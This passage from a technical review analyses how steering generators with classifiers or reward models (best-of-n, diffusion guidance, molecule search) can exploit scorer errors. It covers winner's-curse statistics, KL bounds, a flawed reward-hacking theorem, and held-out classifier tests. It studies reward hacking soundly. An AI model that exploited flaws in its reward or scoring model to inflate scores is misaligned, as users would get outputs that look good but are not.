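With τ = 1, half of any above-average score is, on average, error. The highest of 16 Gaussian draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. S has a standard deviation of 1.41, so the output chosen by best-of-16 has an average score of 2.50 and an average true score of 1.25. With 1,000 draws, the averages are 4.58 and 2.29. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated the item's value.

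Overestimation alone isn't exploitation. In this example the true score keeps rising, but half as fast as the reported one. The steering formula behaves similarly. With the score in the exponent, a strength of w raises the average true score by w and the average error by wτ². The average true score changes linearly with w whenever quality and error are jointly Gaussian, even if they are correlated. It can rise steadily or fall from the start, but it can rise and then fall only under some other distribution.

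Steering can turn into exploitation when the classifier's errors are heavy-tailed. For example, the true score T could still be Gaussian while the chance of an error larger than e falls off only as 1/e³. An output that scores 20 could be truly exceptional, 20 standard deviations above average, but the probability of that is around 10⁻⁸⁹. It is far more likely to be an ordinary output with an error of about 20, which happens roughly once in 8,000 draws. For large s, outputs that score s have an average true score of about 4/s, which is 0.2 for a score of 20 and 0.04 for a score of 100. A more thorough search would therefore return outputs with higher scores but true scores closer to average.

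Keeping the KL divergence small doesn't prevent this. Suppose a sampler behaves like the unsteered generator 99% of the time, and otherwise picks an output whose error exceeds 10,000, which the generator would produce about once in 10¹² draws. The KL divergence is only

0.01 · ln(0.01/10⁻¹²) + 0.99 · ln(0.99) ≈ 0.22

but the average score rises by more than 100, and the average true score hardly moves. In the Gaussian case with τ = 1, the same KL divergence could raise the score by at most 0.94, and half of that would be real improvement. Khalaf and colleagues cite a proof by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can fail in this way.

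How much this matters depends on the kind of score the guide gives. A log-probability can't exceed zero, which limits how much an ordinary classifier can overrate an output. A reward model with unbounded scores has no such limit unless someone clips them. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent of quality and that quality has thin tails. If exceptional outputs were about as common as exceptional errors, a very high score would still be some evidence of quality.

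### How far best-of-n moves from the generator

For best-of-n one can calculate the KL divergence without knowing anything about the classifier. Give each output a rank u between 0 and 1, the fraction of the generator's unsteered outputs that score lower. Ranks of unsteered outputs are then spread evenly over the interval. All n draws have ranks below u with probability uⁿ, so the rank of the winner has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence from the even spread is

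KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n + (n−1) · (average of ln u)

Under this density the average of ln u is −1/n, which gives

KL = ln n − (n−1)/n

For n = 16, the divergence is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84. For n = 1,000 it is 5.91, so taking about sixty times as many draws only roughly triples it.

The calculation assumes that no two draws tie. A real generator has a finite number of outputs and may produce the same one twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) that the formula then gives an upper bound on the divergence. The gap can be large when a few outputs have most of the probability. In the earlier example with three texts, the formula gives 1.40 for ten draws, while the actual divergence is 1.12. With 693 draws, where the repetitive text C is selected half the time, the figures are 5.54 and 3.57.

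A low KL divergence doesn't show that the outputs are safe, because the bound is the same for an excellent ranking and for that ranking reversed. A KL divergence of 1.84 also doesn't by itself keep rare failures rare. Another sampler with that divergence could give about a sixth of its probability to a group of outputs that the generator produces once in a million draws. Best-of-16 can't do this, because the chance that any of its 16 draws falls in the group is at most 16 in a million.

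### When the true score must fall

Khalaf and colleagues tried to prove something stronger, that the true score under best-of-n and similar methods always follows one of a few simple patterns. Write r(u) for the average true score of outputs at rank u. Best-of-n then gives an average true score of

f(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

Their Theorem 1 states that if r is bounded and never negative, f either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. The theorem covers any method that shifts probability towards higher ranks regularly enough as its strength increases, which they define by two conditions on the density of u. The true score may therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise up to the hacking threshold and then fall, or fall and then rise, which they call grokking.

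They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", which oversells it, since steady improvement is one of the four patterns. A more serious problem is that the theorem is false as stated. Suppose that an output either has the wanted attribute or lacks it, and sort the outputs by the classifier's score:

- The bottom 50% lack the attribute.
- The next 40% have it.
- The next 9% lack it but fool the classifier.
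- The top 1% have it so plainly that nothing else scores as high.

Best-of-n returns an output with the attribute with probability (0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ) + (1 − 0.99ⁿ).

| Number of draws n | Chance that the chosen output has the attribute |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 25 | 29% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

The true score rises, falls and then rises again. Someone who stopped measuring at n = 25 would see ordinary reward hacking and conclude that further search would not help.

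The error is in the last step of the proof. The derivative of f is

f′(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · (1/n + ln u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

The bracket is negative at low ranks and positive at high ones, so it changes sign once. Khalaf and colleagues then apply a theorem by Karlin, which says that averaging a function over a well-behaved family of densities can't create extra sign changes. That theorem needs the function to stay the same as n varies, but the bracket depends on n. It changes sign at a rank of 0.37 when n = 1 and at 0.94 when n = 16.

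The claim holds for best-of-n under a stronger assumption. If the true score rises with rank up to some point and only falls after it, then Karlin's theorem, applied to r(u) − c for every constant c, shows that f turns at most once. HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' procedure for choosing n, depends on there being a single peak. The assumption may well describe many classifiers, but it concerns how their mistakes are arranged, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

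A simpler argument requires almost no assumptions. As n grows, best-of-n returns outputs from closer to the top of the classifier's ranking, so the true score approaches the quality of the top-ranked outputs. If these are worse than the outputs returned at some moderate n, the true score must eventually fall. Whether they are worse depends on the classifier and generator, and the only way to find out is to have a better judge evaluate the outputs the classifier scores highest.

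These results do not automatically apply to gradient steering. Best-of-n and the exact steering formula treat all outputs with the same score alike, so the average quality at each score level, r(u), stays fixed as the steering strength changes. A gradient sampler may instead produce mostly the worst of the outputs that score 0.99. In that case, r(u) gets worse as the strength increases, and a ranking that looks sound on the generator's unsteered outputs does not guarantee that steering will improve quality.

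### What guided image samplers draw from

Guided diffusion doesn't in general sample from the distribution that the steering formula describes, even if the generator and the classifier are both perfect. The analysis so far has mostly assumed that it does.

Guidance adds noise and steers in the wrong order. To sample from the steered distribution, the sampler would have to add noise to that distribution and use the slope of the resulting log-density at every noise level. Guidance instead adds noise to the original distribution and then steers the noisy version. The two procedures agree when there is no noise and generally disagree otherwise. Earlier researchers had noticed the mismatch, and *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) worked out where the samples end up in some simple cases.

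In one of these, two classes occupy separate intervals on a line, one to the left of zero and one to the right. A perfect classifier assigns probability 1 to the right-hand class at every point in the right-hand interval. Since 1 raised to any power is still 1, the steering formula gives the same distribution at every strength. But the guided sampler still pushes samples towards the far right edge of the interval, and more so as the strength grows.

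This happens because noise blurs the classes together. A noisy point near the middle could have come from either class, while one far to the right almost certainly came from the right-hand class. The noisy classifier therefore has a slope that the clean one lacks, and guidance multiplies that slope. Samples move towards the most extreme members of the class, even though the clean classifier scores them no higher than other members. This involves no classifier error, though the result can look like exploitation.

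The proof holds only for very large w. It shows that samples land within a distance of the edge proportional to 1/√(ln w), but it doesn't specify the constant. The value of 1/√(ln w) falls slowly, from 0.47 at w = 100 to 0.27 at w = 1,000,000. The effect also occurs at smaller w. Chidambaram and colleagues also study two overlapping Gaussian classes, with means of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1, for which the sampler's equation is simple enough to solve numerically. In the table, w is the strength of the guidance added to a generator that already receives the label, as in Ho and Salimans's method.

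| Strength w | Median of the intended distribution | Median of the guided samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 2.6 | about 10 |

At w = 3, an ordinary setting, guidance moves the median more than twice as far as the formula asks for.

The third theorem of Chidambaram and colleagues allows for errors in the generator. In the example with two intervals, a strongly guided sample first swings out past the edge of the data and returns late in the process. There are almost no training examples outside the data, so the generator's predictions there can be badly wrong without affecting its average error. They prove that for any average error above zero, there are distributions and generators for which strong enough guidance almost always leaves the sample outside the data. Better training helps very little in this worst case, because the guidance strength at which the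 proof applies grows roughly as the square root of ln ln(1/error). Like the ripple, this is an existence proof, and it describes over-steering, because the generator's errors cause the failure even if the classifier is flawless.

The researchers looked for the same behaviour in images. On handwritten digits, the overshoot and return appeared at high strengths, and the best-looking samples came from w = 3, the largest value tested that avoided it. On ImageNet, using Dhariwal and Nichol's models, it didn't appear even at a guidance scale of 25, probably because the classes there are not cleanly separated. High scales did push more pixel values outside the valid range of 0 to 255. A scale of 5 was the largest without such errors, and the researchers thought it gave the best images. They call this a minimal demonstration, which seems right because they judged only a handful of classes by eye.

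These proofs also cover only one dimension, whereas pictures have many thousands. Lehman Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance* that this makes a great difference. They simulated two Gaussian classes whose centres move apart as the number of dimensions grows. In 2 dimensions, guidance overshot the class centre and reduced the variety of the samples. In 200 dimensions, both effects practically vanished, even at a guidance strength of 15. When classes are well separated, a sample's class is settled early, while the sample is still mostly noise. After that, the generator makes the same prediction with and without the label, so the guidance term, which is the difference between the two predictions, drops to zero.

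The result is reassuring about variety in well-separated classes, but it depends partly on the sampler. Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues add fresh noise at every step, which gradually erases the effect of an early push. Chidambaram and colleagues analysed a sampler that adds no noise, and its equation for Gaussian classes with a standard deviation of 1 preserves the displacement from that push. At w = 3, the median sample stays about 1.3 standard deviations too far out, however far apart the classes are. In 200 dimensions this affects only one direction, so it may be hard to see. ImageNet also has many similar dog breeds, which are hardly well-separated classes.

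Guidance that misses its intended distribution can still improve samples by another measure. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) proves that, for nearly any data distribution, classifier-free guidance lowers the average of 1/p(c|x), where p(c|x) is the true probability that sample x belongs to the requested class c. The main proof assumes exact predictions and infinitely small steps, but a separate result shows that a practical sampler can come close to this ideal.

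The average of 1/p(c|x) depends mostly on the worst samples, because a sample with probability 0.01 contributes 100 and one with probability 0.9 contributes 1.1. The average can therefore improve while the typical sample gets worse. For example, if guidance raises one sample's probability from 0.01 to 0.1 and lowers another's from 0.9 to 0.5, the average of 1/p falls from about 51 to 6, a large improvement by the theorem's measure, but the average probability also falls, from 0.46 to 0.30.

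Some samples do get worse in practice. Jiao and colleagues ran guided and unguided samplers from the same starting noise and compared each pair of results. They did this 10,000 times per strength for a one-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, and for 20 pictures from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which an Inception classifier scored. At every strength they tried, guidance lowered the class probability of some samples, even as the average that the theorem describes kept improving. An earlier version of the work, *Provable Efficiency of Guidance in Diffusion Models for General Data Distribution* (Li and Jiao, 2025), contrasts this with a proof by Wu and colleagues that guidance never lowers the probability for certain Gaussian mixtures, a guarantee that evidently doesn't extend to data in general.

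A guarantee about the true class probability also doesn't cover a weak guide, whose probabilities are wrong. Jiao and colleagues also prove that, for any reward function, including a learned one, their version of reward guidance raises the average reward (or the average of its exponential, if the reward can be negative) above that of the unguided sampler. If the reward model is flawed, this proves only that the proxy score goes up, which can happen whether the samples are good or exploit the model's flaws.

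## Steered images and molecules scored by a second classifier

When steering raises a classifier's score, the outputs may have more of the attribute, or they may be exploiting the classifier's mistakes. One way to tell is to score the same outputs with a held-out classifier that wasn't used for steering. Any competent classifier should recognise a picture that really shows a goldfish, but a pattern that raises the score only because of one network's weights should have much less effect on another network. A steering score far above the held-out score therefore suggests exploitation.

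Both a small and a large gap between the two classifiers' scores can mislead. Classifiers trained on similar data often share mistakes, so they may agree on a wrong answer. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that uses the ocean as a cue for "shark" and so may fail on a shark lying on sand. If other classifiers have learned the same cue, a sampler could raise all their scores by producing empty blue water. When the gap is large, the held-out classifier may be giving steered pictures low scores because it is poor at pictures of that kind in general. Its score is hard to interpret without its scores on real examples and the generator's unsteered outputs for comparison.

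### Guidance at strengths 1 and 10

Dhariwal and Nichol's early experiments had no held-out classifier for the requested class, but the steering classifier's score was still visibly misleading at strength 1. It gave the requested class a probability of 50% on pictures that did not look like that class. Unguided pictures would average 0.1%, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and the generator was unconditional, meaning it never received a class label. At strength 10, the probability was nearly 100%, and the pictures requested as "Pembroke Welsh corgi" looked much more like corgis.

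Here the score was misleading at the lower strength, the reverse of the example with three texts, where weak steering helped and strong steering led to exploitation. Dhariwal and Nichol judged the match by eye and gave no count, but they reported automatic measures for two generators, one unconditional and one that receives the class label.

| Generator | Guidance strength | FID | sFID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
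|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | none | 26.21 | 6.35 | 39.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Unconditional | 1 | 33.03 | 6.99 | 32.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Unconditional | 10 | 12.00 | 10.40 | 95.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Conditional | none | 10.94 | 6.02 | 100.98 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 1 | 4.59 | 5.25 | 186.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Conditional | 10 | 9.11 | 10.93 | 283.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

FID and the Inception Score both rely on Inception, an image classifier that took no part in the steering. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares a set of generated pictures with a set of photographs. It passes both sets through Inception, takes the mean m and covariance matrix C of the network's internal features for each set, and computes

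FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Lower is better, and identical sets score zero. The variant sFID uses features that keep more information about where things are in the picture. The Inception Score uses the classifier's probabilities instead:

IS = exp(average over pictures x of KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y)))

The Inception Score (IS) is high when the Inception classifier assigns a high probability to one class for each picture and the pictures together cover many classes. If all 1,000 classes are equally common, 1,000/IS is roughly the number of classes over which Inception spreads its probability for a typical picture. That number is about 30 for the unconditional generator at guidance strength 1 and about 10 at strength 10.

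Precision measures realism as the fraction of generated images that fall within the region occupied by real ones. Recall measures variety as the fraction of real images that fall within the region occupied by generated ones.

In theory, guiding the unconditional generator at strength 1 shouldn't change these measures. With exact models, it would sample from each class's own distribution, so if the requests covered the classes in their usual proportions, the whole set would have the same distribution as the unguided pictures. However, FID rose from 26 to 33 and the Inception Score fell from 40 to 33. Chidambaram and colleagues analysed a mismatch between steering a noisy distribution and adding noise to a steered one, but it can't be the cause here, because the two agree at strength 1 for an unconditional generator. The remaining possible causes are errors in the classifier's gradients, errors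 in the generator's predictions, and the limited number of steps.

Collins and colleagues describe a similar failure in classifiers that lack training against adversarial changes. Such classifiers typically lead the sampler to coherent pictures that they label as the requested class but that don't show it. Collins and colleagues suggest that the generator keeps the picture near natural images while the classifier moves it towards the closest region with the requested label, which often consists of adversarial examples. Weak guidance might be enough to reach such a region, while strong guidance from the first noisy steps might change what the picture depicts. This is only a conjecture about Dhariwal and Nichol's pictures, because their classifier was trained on noisy images, which Collins and colleagues count as a form of adversarial training.

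For the conditional generator, the measures show a loss of variety but no clear exploitation. Precision was 0.69 without guidance, 0.82 at strength 1 and 0.88 at strength 10, while recall fell from 0.63 to 0.52 and then 0.32. FID, which depends on both, was best at strength 1. At strength 10, FID was still slightly better than without guidance, but sFID was much worse.

### The dispute over FID and Inception Score

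Ho and Salimans suspected that guidance acts as an attack on a classifier. Such an attack could also explain good FID and Inception Score values if the steering classifier's errors carry over to the Inception network. That is plausible because both networks learned to recognise ImageNet classes.

The Inception Score is the more vulnerable of the two. It rises with the classifier's confidence but doesn't measure whether a picture belongs to the class the user requested. A sampler that produced perfect tigers when asked for leopards, and vice versa, wouldn't score lower.

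The improvement in FID is harder to explain this way, because raising the probability of one class in each picture would not obviously bring the mean and spread of the whole set's features closer to those of photographs. For the conditional generator, FID fell from 10.94 to 4.59 at strength 1, so at least part of the improvement was probably real.

Ho and Salimans tested whether classifier-free guidance, which uses no classifier gradients, could produce the same improvements. They obtained the following results on 128 by 128 pixel images with 256 sampling steps.

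| Strength w | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

As with classifier guidance, FID improves at first and then worsens, while the Inception Score keeps rising. Ho and Salimans beat Dhariwal and Nichol's best FID at this size, 2.97, but used about twice as much computation per step. With half as many steps, Ho and Salimans's best FID was 3.02, which is marginally worse.

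The experiment proves that a generator can reach these FID scores without fooling a classifier. But two methods can reach the same FID for different reasons, so images steered by a classifier may still have fooled it. To learn whether Dhariwal and Nichol's images exploited their classifier, someone would have to examine those images with another classifier.

The last row also shows that a high Inception Score guarantees little. At w = 4, the score is five times that of unguided pictures, but FID is three times worse. Strong guidance of either kind makes pictures more typical of their class, which raises the Inception Score, but the score doesn't account for the variety lost within each class.

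### GLIDE and the CLIP score

In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) compared two kinds of guidance and found that a second model scored one higher while human judges preferred the other. GLIDE is a text-to-image system whose main generator has 3.5 billion parameters. One version used classifier-free guidance and the other used CLIP guidance. CLIP is a pair of networks that turn an image x and a caption c into lists of numbers, f(x) and g(c). It is trained to make the product f(x) · g(c) large when the caption belongs to the image and small when it doesn't. CLIP guidance follows the gradient of this product rather than that of a class probability.

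Nichol and colleagues compared classifier-free guidance with CLIP guidance over a range of strengths, using captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Classifier-free guidance was as good or better on nearly the whole trade-off between FID and Inception Score, and between precision and recall. But CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score far more. This score measured how well pictures matched their captions, using a different CLIP model from the one that steered. Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was finding adversarial examples for the evaluating model.

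People then compared pairs of pictures, choosing the one that looked more photorealistic or that better matched the caption. Each question received 1,000 comparisons, and a tie counted as half a win for each side. The results were summarised as Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A lead of D points corresponds to an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

| Guidance | Photorealism | Match to caption |
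|---|---|---|
| None | −88.6 | −106.2 |
| CLIP | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| Classifier-free | 82.7 | 110.9 |

By these ratings, a classifier-free picture would beat a CLIP-guided one about 62% of the time on matching the caption and 71% on realism. The CLIP model used for evaluation therefore ranked the two methods in the wrong order, even though a different model had steered the generator.

CLIP guidance still improved how well pictures matched their captions, which is what CLIP scored, but it barely improved realism. People would prefer a CLIP-guided picture to an unguided one about 69% of the time for caption match and 52% of the time for realism. The CLIP score therefore exaggerated a real gain, which falls short of exploitation in the strict sense.

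The comparison probably shows CLIP guidance at its best. Nichol and colleagues used human ratings to choose each method's guidance strength, which would exclude any setting where exploitation visibly spoiled the pictures. They also computed the CLIP scores on 64 by 64 pixel pictures, whereas people saw versions that a second network had enlarged to 256 by 256. The enlargement may have removed some fine patterns that CLIP responded to.

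It is unclear how independent the evaluating model was of the steering CLIP. Half of the steering CLIP's training data was the data used for the original CLIP models, one of which did the evaluating. Both models were also trained on the same kind of task. Shared biases could make both overrate the same images, even without the tiny, carefully optimised changes that "adversarial example" usually suggests. The human ratings show that the evaluator's ranking was wrong, but not which features caused the error.

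The same study also includes a comparison that uses CLIP as a selector instead of a source of gradients. The rival system, DALL-E, can generate many pictures and keep the one that CLIP scores highest, which is best-of-n. For the samples printed in the paper, n was 256. Here too, optimizing the CLIP score improved the match to the caption but did little for realism. In DALL-E's more varied setting, people preferred GLIDE's match to the caption 83% of the time without this selection and 71% with it, which means that selection doubled DALL-E's odds of winning. In the other setting, GLIDE's share fell from 80% to 69%. For photorealism, GLIDE's share went from 91% to 89% in one setting and from 84% to 87% in the other.

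### The same pictures, three classifiers

Dinh, Liu and Xu (2024) report the most direct test on images in *Compress Guidance in Conditional Diffusion Sampling*. They used Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier to guide the generation of 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet pictures, then measured how often three classifiers assigned the finished pictures to the requested class. The rate was 90.8% for the steering classifier, 62.5% for a second classifier with the same architecture but different weights, and 34.2% for ResNet-152, a widely used image classifier.

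Dinh and colleagues call this "model-fitting", by analogy with overfitting, in which a network does well on its training examples and poorly on new ones. Steering changes the picture while the classifier stays fixed, so the picture can come to suit that classifier and fail with others.

They also tracked each classifier's loss over the 250 denoising steps. The loss is −log p(y|x_t), so it is close to zero when the classifier gives the requested class a probability near 1, and about 6.9 when it spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 classes. The steering classifier's loss levelled off near zero within about the first 120 steps, while the image was still noisy. The twin's loss stayed high for much longer and fell as the denoising finished, but it never got as low as the steering classifier's.

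These curves suggest that guidance first changes the noisy picture in ways that greatly raise the steering classifier's confidence in the class but mostly not the twin's, and that features that also raise the twin's confidence appear later, as the generator fills in the picture. It would have helped to report both classifiers' losses on real photographs with the same amount of noise. If the steering classifier is also nearly certain about those, its early confidence is weaker evidence of exploitation.

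The curve for ResNet-152 adds little. It is an off-the-shelf classifier for ordinary photographs, so its loss on half-finished pictures would probably be high with or without steering. Only its 34.2% accuracy on finished guided pictures is relevant, and that is hard to interpret without its accuracy on real photographs of the same size. A classifier designed for larger photographs may do badly on any picture 64 pixels wide. If it recognised 35% of real photographs at that size, 34.2% would be excellent, but if it recognised 70%, it would be recognising guided pictures only about half as often as real ones.

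For the other two classifiers, an appendix reports the accuracy on real images, which changes how the main result looks.

| Classifier | Real images | Unguided pictures | Guided pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering classifier | 64.5% | not reported | 90.8% |
| Twin | 63.5% | not reported | 62.5% |
| ResNet-152 | not reported | not reported | 34.2% |

The twin recognises guided pictures almost as often as photographs, so the drop from 90.8% to 62.5% doesn't mean that a third of the guided pictures fail to show their class. The anomaly is the steering classifier's own score, which is 26 points higher on guided pictures than on real ones. By the twin's standard, steering made the steering classifier much more certain of the guided pictures than it should be.

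The twin is also a lenient test, because Dinh and colleagues made it by copying the steering classifier and training the copy for another 10,000 steps. The two probably still share many errors, so some of the 62.5% may be pictures that both misclassify in the same way. A classifier of equal accuracy trained from scratch might have given a lower figure.

We can't tell from the table how much the steering helped, because it has no scores for unguided pictures. An unconditional generator would match the requested class about 0.1% of the time by chance, so 62.5% would be a very large gain. A generator that already receives the label might have scored well with the twin classifier without steering, and guidance might then have added little or done harm. The paper includes experiments with both kinds of generator.

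Dinh and colleagues also noticed in the pictures that guidance towards "goldfish" sometimes concentrated on the colour orange and neglected other details. The same researchers, Dinh, Liu and Xu, had published similar examples in 2023 in *Rethinking Conditional Diffusion Sampling with Progressive Guidance*. Their classifier labelled animals with badly formed features with high confidence, including a leopard without a proper face, which suggests exploitation. Pictures of Brittany spaniels often collapsed to a frontal view of the head, the part that best distinguishes the breed, which suggests a loss of variety. The leopard and spaniel pictures are selected examples, so they show that these failures happen but not how often.

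### Three forests for each molecule

Researchers who design molecules ran a more complete version of this test several years earlier. A generator proposes chemical structures, and a classifier estimates whether each would act on a chosen protein. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, used three proteins that matter in drug research, called JAK2, EGFR and DRD2. For each one they divided the known molecules into two halves with the same proportion of active ones, and trained three classifiers:

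- The steering classifier learned from the first half.
- The second classifier learned from the same half but started from a different random seed.
- The third classifier learned from the other half.

A gap between the first two scores can come only from chance differences in training, since the training data were identical. A larger gap between the first and third scores would show that the choice of training molecules also matters.

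All three were random forests, collections of decision trees whose score is the share of trees that vote "active". A random forest has no useful gradient, so the search could use only its scores. One search method mutated and recombined molecules, another repeatedly retrained a neural network on the best molecules it had generated, and the third moved a swarm of points through a neural network's internal representation of molecules. The second method changes the generator's weights, unlike the steering methods described so far, but all three methods try to maximize a fixed classifier's score.

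The steering score rose faster than the other two scores for every protein and every search method, according to *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a detailed summary of the study. The gap was larger for the classifier trained on the other half of the data. Its score sometimes stopped rising or fell while the steering score kept rising. The best-scoring molecules also tended to resemble the active molecules in the first half, and many contained unstable or highly unusual fragments that a chemist would reject. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search was exploiting quirks of one classifier and its data.

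### Whether the classifiers agreed in the first place

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, replied that this conclusion depends on the untested assumption that real molecules with high scores from the steering classifier also get high scores from the other two. If they don't, a gap between the classifiers' scores will appear as soon as the search finds molecules that the steering classifier scores highly, even if those molecules are ordinary.

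The assumption was doubtful because only 40 of the 842 molecules in the EGFR data were active, which left about 20 active examples in each half. Two classifiers trained on so few active examples can have similar average accuracy and still disagree about which molecules are best.

Langevin and colleagues set aside a tenth of the molecules, trained the three classifiers on the rest, and compared their scores on the held-out molecules. Because few of these had high scores, they added close chemical variants to get smoother estimates. The classifiers already disagreed on these molecules. Among those with the highest steering scores, the steering classifier and the one trained on the other half differed by about 0.3 on average. For EGFR, the best molecules scored between 0.5 and 0.6 with the steering classifier and below 0.2 with the other. A search that only found more molecules like these would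 show the same gap.

They next calculated what the other two scores should be if the search only found molecules with higher steering scores. At each stage, they looked up the scores the other classifiers gave to real molecules with steering scores similar to those of the current molecules, and used them to form a range that should contain 95% of the results. The scores from the actual searches didn't fall below this range. They concluded that the earlier disagreement could account for the whole effect.

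This test is weaker than it sounds because it compares average search results with a range for individual molecules, which vary a great deal. Suppose individual scores should range from 0.05 to 0.60 and average 0.30. An observed average of 0.10 would be inside the range but far below the expected average. The test also depends on having real molecules with similar steering scores. If a search for EGFR molecules reaches steering scores well above 0.6, the set-aside molecules give little idea of what scores to expect from the other classifiers.

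In a second experiment, Langevin and colleagues repeated the searches on two tasks where the classifiers already agreed about real molecules. One used a different protein, ALDH1, with pairs of similar molecules divided between the two halves. The other used JAK2 with a modified forest. The gap largely disappeared. This supports their explanation, but they had also started these searches from the molecules they had set aside instead of a random sample of a large chemical database. Starting close to the training data may itself have kept the search away from molecules on which the classifiers disagree.

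When presenting the results, the paper says that disagreement can't be ruled out as the full explanation, and that the searches may still exploit biases. The discussion makes a stronger claim, that exploitation is not the explanation. The evidence supports only the more cautious claim.

The reply doesn't change the fact that a user who optimizes one of these classifiers gets molecules that an equally accurate classifier rates much lower. The high scores are unreliable whether the search discovered new errors or only selected molecules the classifier was already wrong about. The second case is the winner's curse from the theory of best-of-n. It would appear even with a flawless search, and the natural response is better data or a better classifier.

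Agreement between classifiers didn't guarantee useful molecules either. On the ALDH1 task, where all three scores rose together, the retrained network still produced structures with repeated rings and long chains of sulphur atoms that Langevin and colleagues called highly unlike drugs. The classifiers may have correctly predicted that such molecules would be active, but nobody had trained them to predict whether a molecule is stable or possible to make. No laboratory test established whether the molecules were active.

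Recent work treats the problem as unsolved. A 2025 review, *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design*, lists exploitation of unintended biases in the scoring function among the field's main challenges. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes a persistent failure mode in which a model maximizes a score that doesn't reflect the biological goal, and *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* (2026) says that reward exploitation remains a risk. These warnings from reviews and guidelines are not a substitute for repeating the three-classifier experiment on larger datasets.

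### The same objection applied to the images

Langevin and colleagues' objection applies equally to the gap between 90.8% and 62.5%. The steering classifier and its twin have almost the same accuracy on photographs, but they may not recognise the same ones. Perhaps the twin does no better than 62.5% on any set of pictures that the steering classifier mostly gets right.

The published accuracies allow a rough check. Let a be the twin's accuracy on photographs that the steering classifier labels correctly, and b its accuracy on those that the steering classifier gets wrong. The accuracies on real images require

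0.645a + 0.355b = 0.635

Now suppose that guided pictures were simply a selection of normal pictures, chosen so that the steering classifier is right about 90.8% of them. The twin's accuracy on the selection would be

0.908a + 0.092b

If the two classifiers' errors were unrelated, a, b and the twin's expected accuracy on the selection would all be 63.5%. The observed accuracy is almost the same, at 62.5%, so in that case disagreement would explain the entire gap. But the expected accuracy would be 76% if a were 80%, and 83% if a were 90%.

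The two classifiers' errors are very unlikely to be unrelated, because some photographs are harder than others for every classifier and the twin began as a copy of the steering classifier. The twin's accuracy should therefore be well above 63.5%, both on photographs that the steering classifier gets right and on guided pictures. Its observed accuracy on guided pictures is only 62.5%. On these figures, prior disagreement explains the image result less well than it explains the molecule result, and some of the steering classifier's extra confidence probably comes from features that the search found.

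The calculation assumes that guided pictures are as clear as photographs, but generated pictures are often less clear. The generator's ordinary flaws might lower the twin's accuracy by 10 or 20 points even without exploitation. Using the twin to score unguided pictures from a generator that receives the class label would separate the two explanations. If the twin recognised 62% of those as well, guidance would have raised the steering classifier's score without making the class any easier for the twin to recognise. If it recognised only 40%, guidance would have made the class easier to recognise as well as inflating the steering classifier's score.

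The accuracies also come from a single guidance strength, so we can't tell from them whether the twin's score was still rising at that strength or had begun to fall. A fall would be much stronger evidence of exploitation than a gap. The molecule experiments tracked the scores throughout the search, and in some of them the held-out score fell.

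## Steered text rated by people, and the cost in fluency

Classifiers trained on similar data can share mistakes, so high scores from two of them don't prove that a text has the wanted attribute. People can usually settle the question by reading the text, because a passage is cheerful or insulting only if readers take it that way. Some classifiers also define an attribute by how readers react. Perspective, a commercial classifier that researchers often use to score toxicity, counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Readers also notice when a text is clumsy or makes no sense, which an attribute classifier isn't trained to judge.

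### How people rate a text

In some studies, readers rate each text on a scale, such as 1 to 5 for fluency. In others, they compare two texts and choose which has more of the attribute, usually with "both" and "neither" as options.

Whether people rate texts one at a time or compare them side by side can change the result. In *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), See, Roller and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with versions of a chatbot and rate how interesting each one was. Versions steered to use rarer words showed no clear advantage. When crowdworkers instead compared two conversations side by side, the same versions won between 56% and 84% of the time against a version without that steering.

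Most studies count repetition instead of asking raters about it. A common measure, Dist-1, is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and Dist-2 and Dist-3 do the same for runs of two and three words. The word "great" written a hundred times has a Dist-1 of 0.01.

Human ratings are noisy and expensive, so the samples are small. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues had at least three people judge the toxicity of each text. Agreement between raters was 0.48, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The researchers considered this fair, and similar to earlier work on toxicity.

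### PPLM's sentiment test

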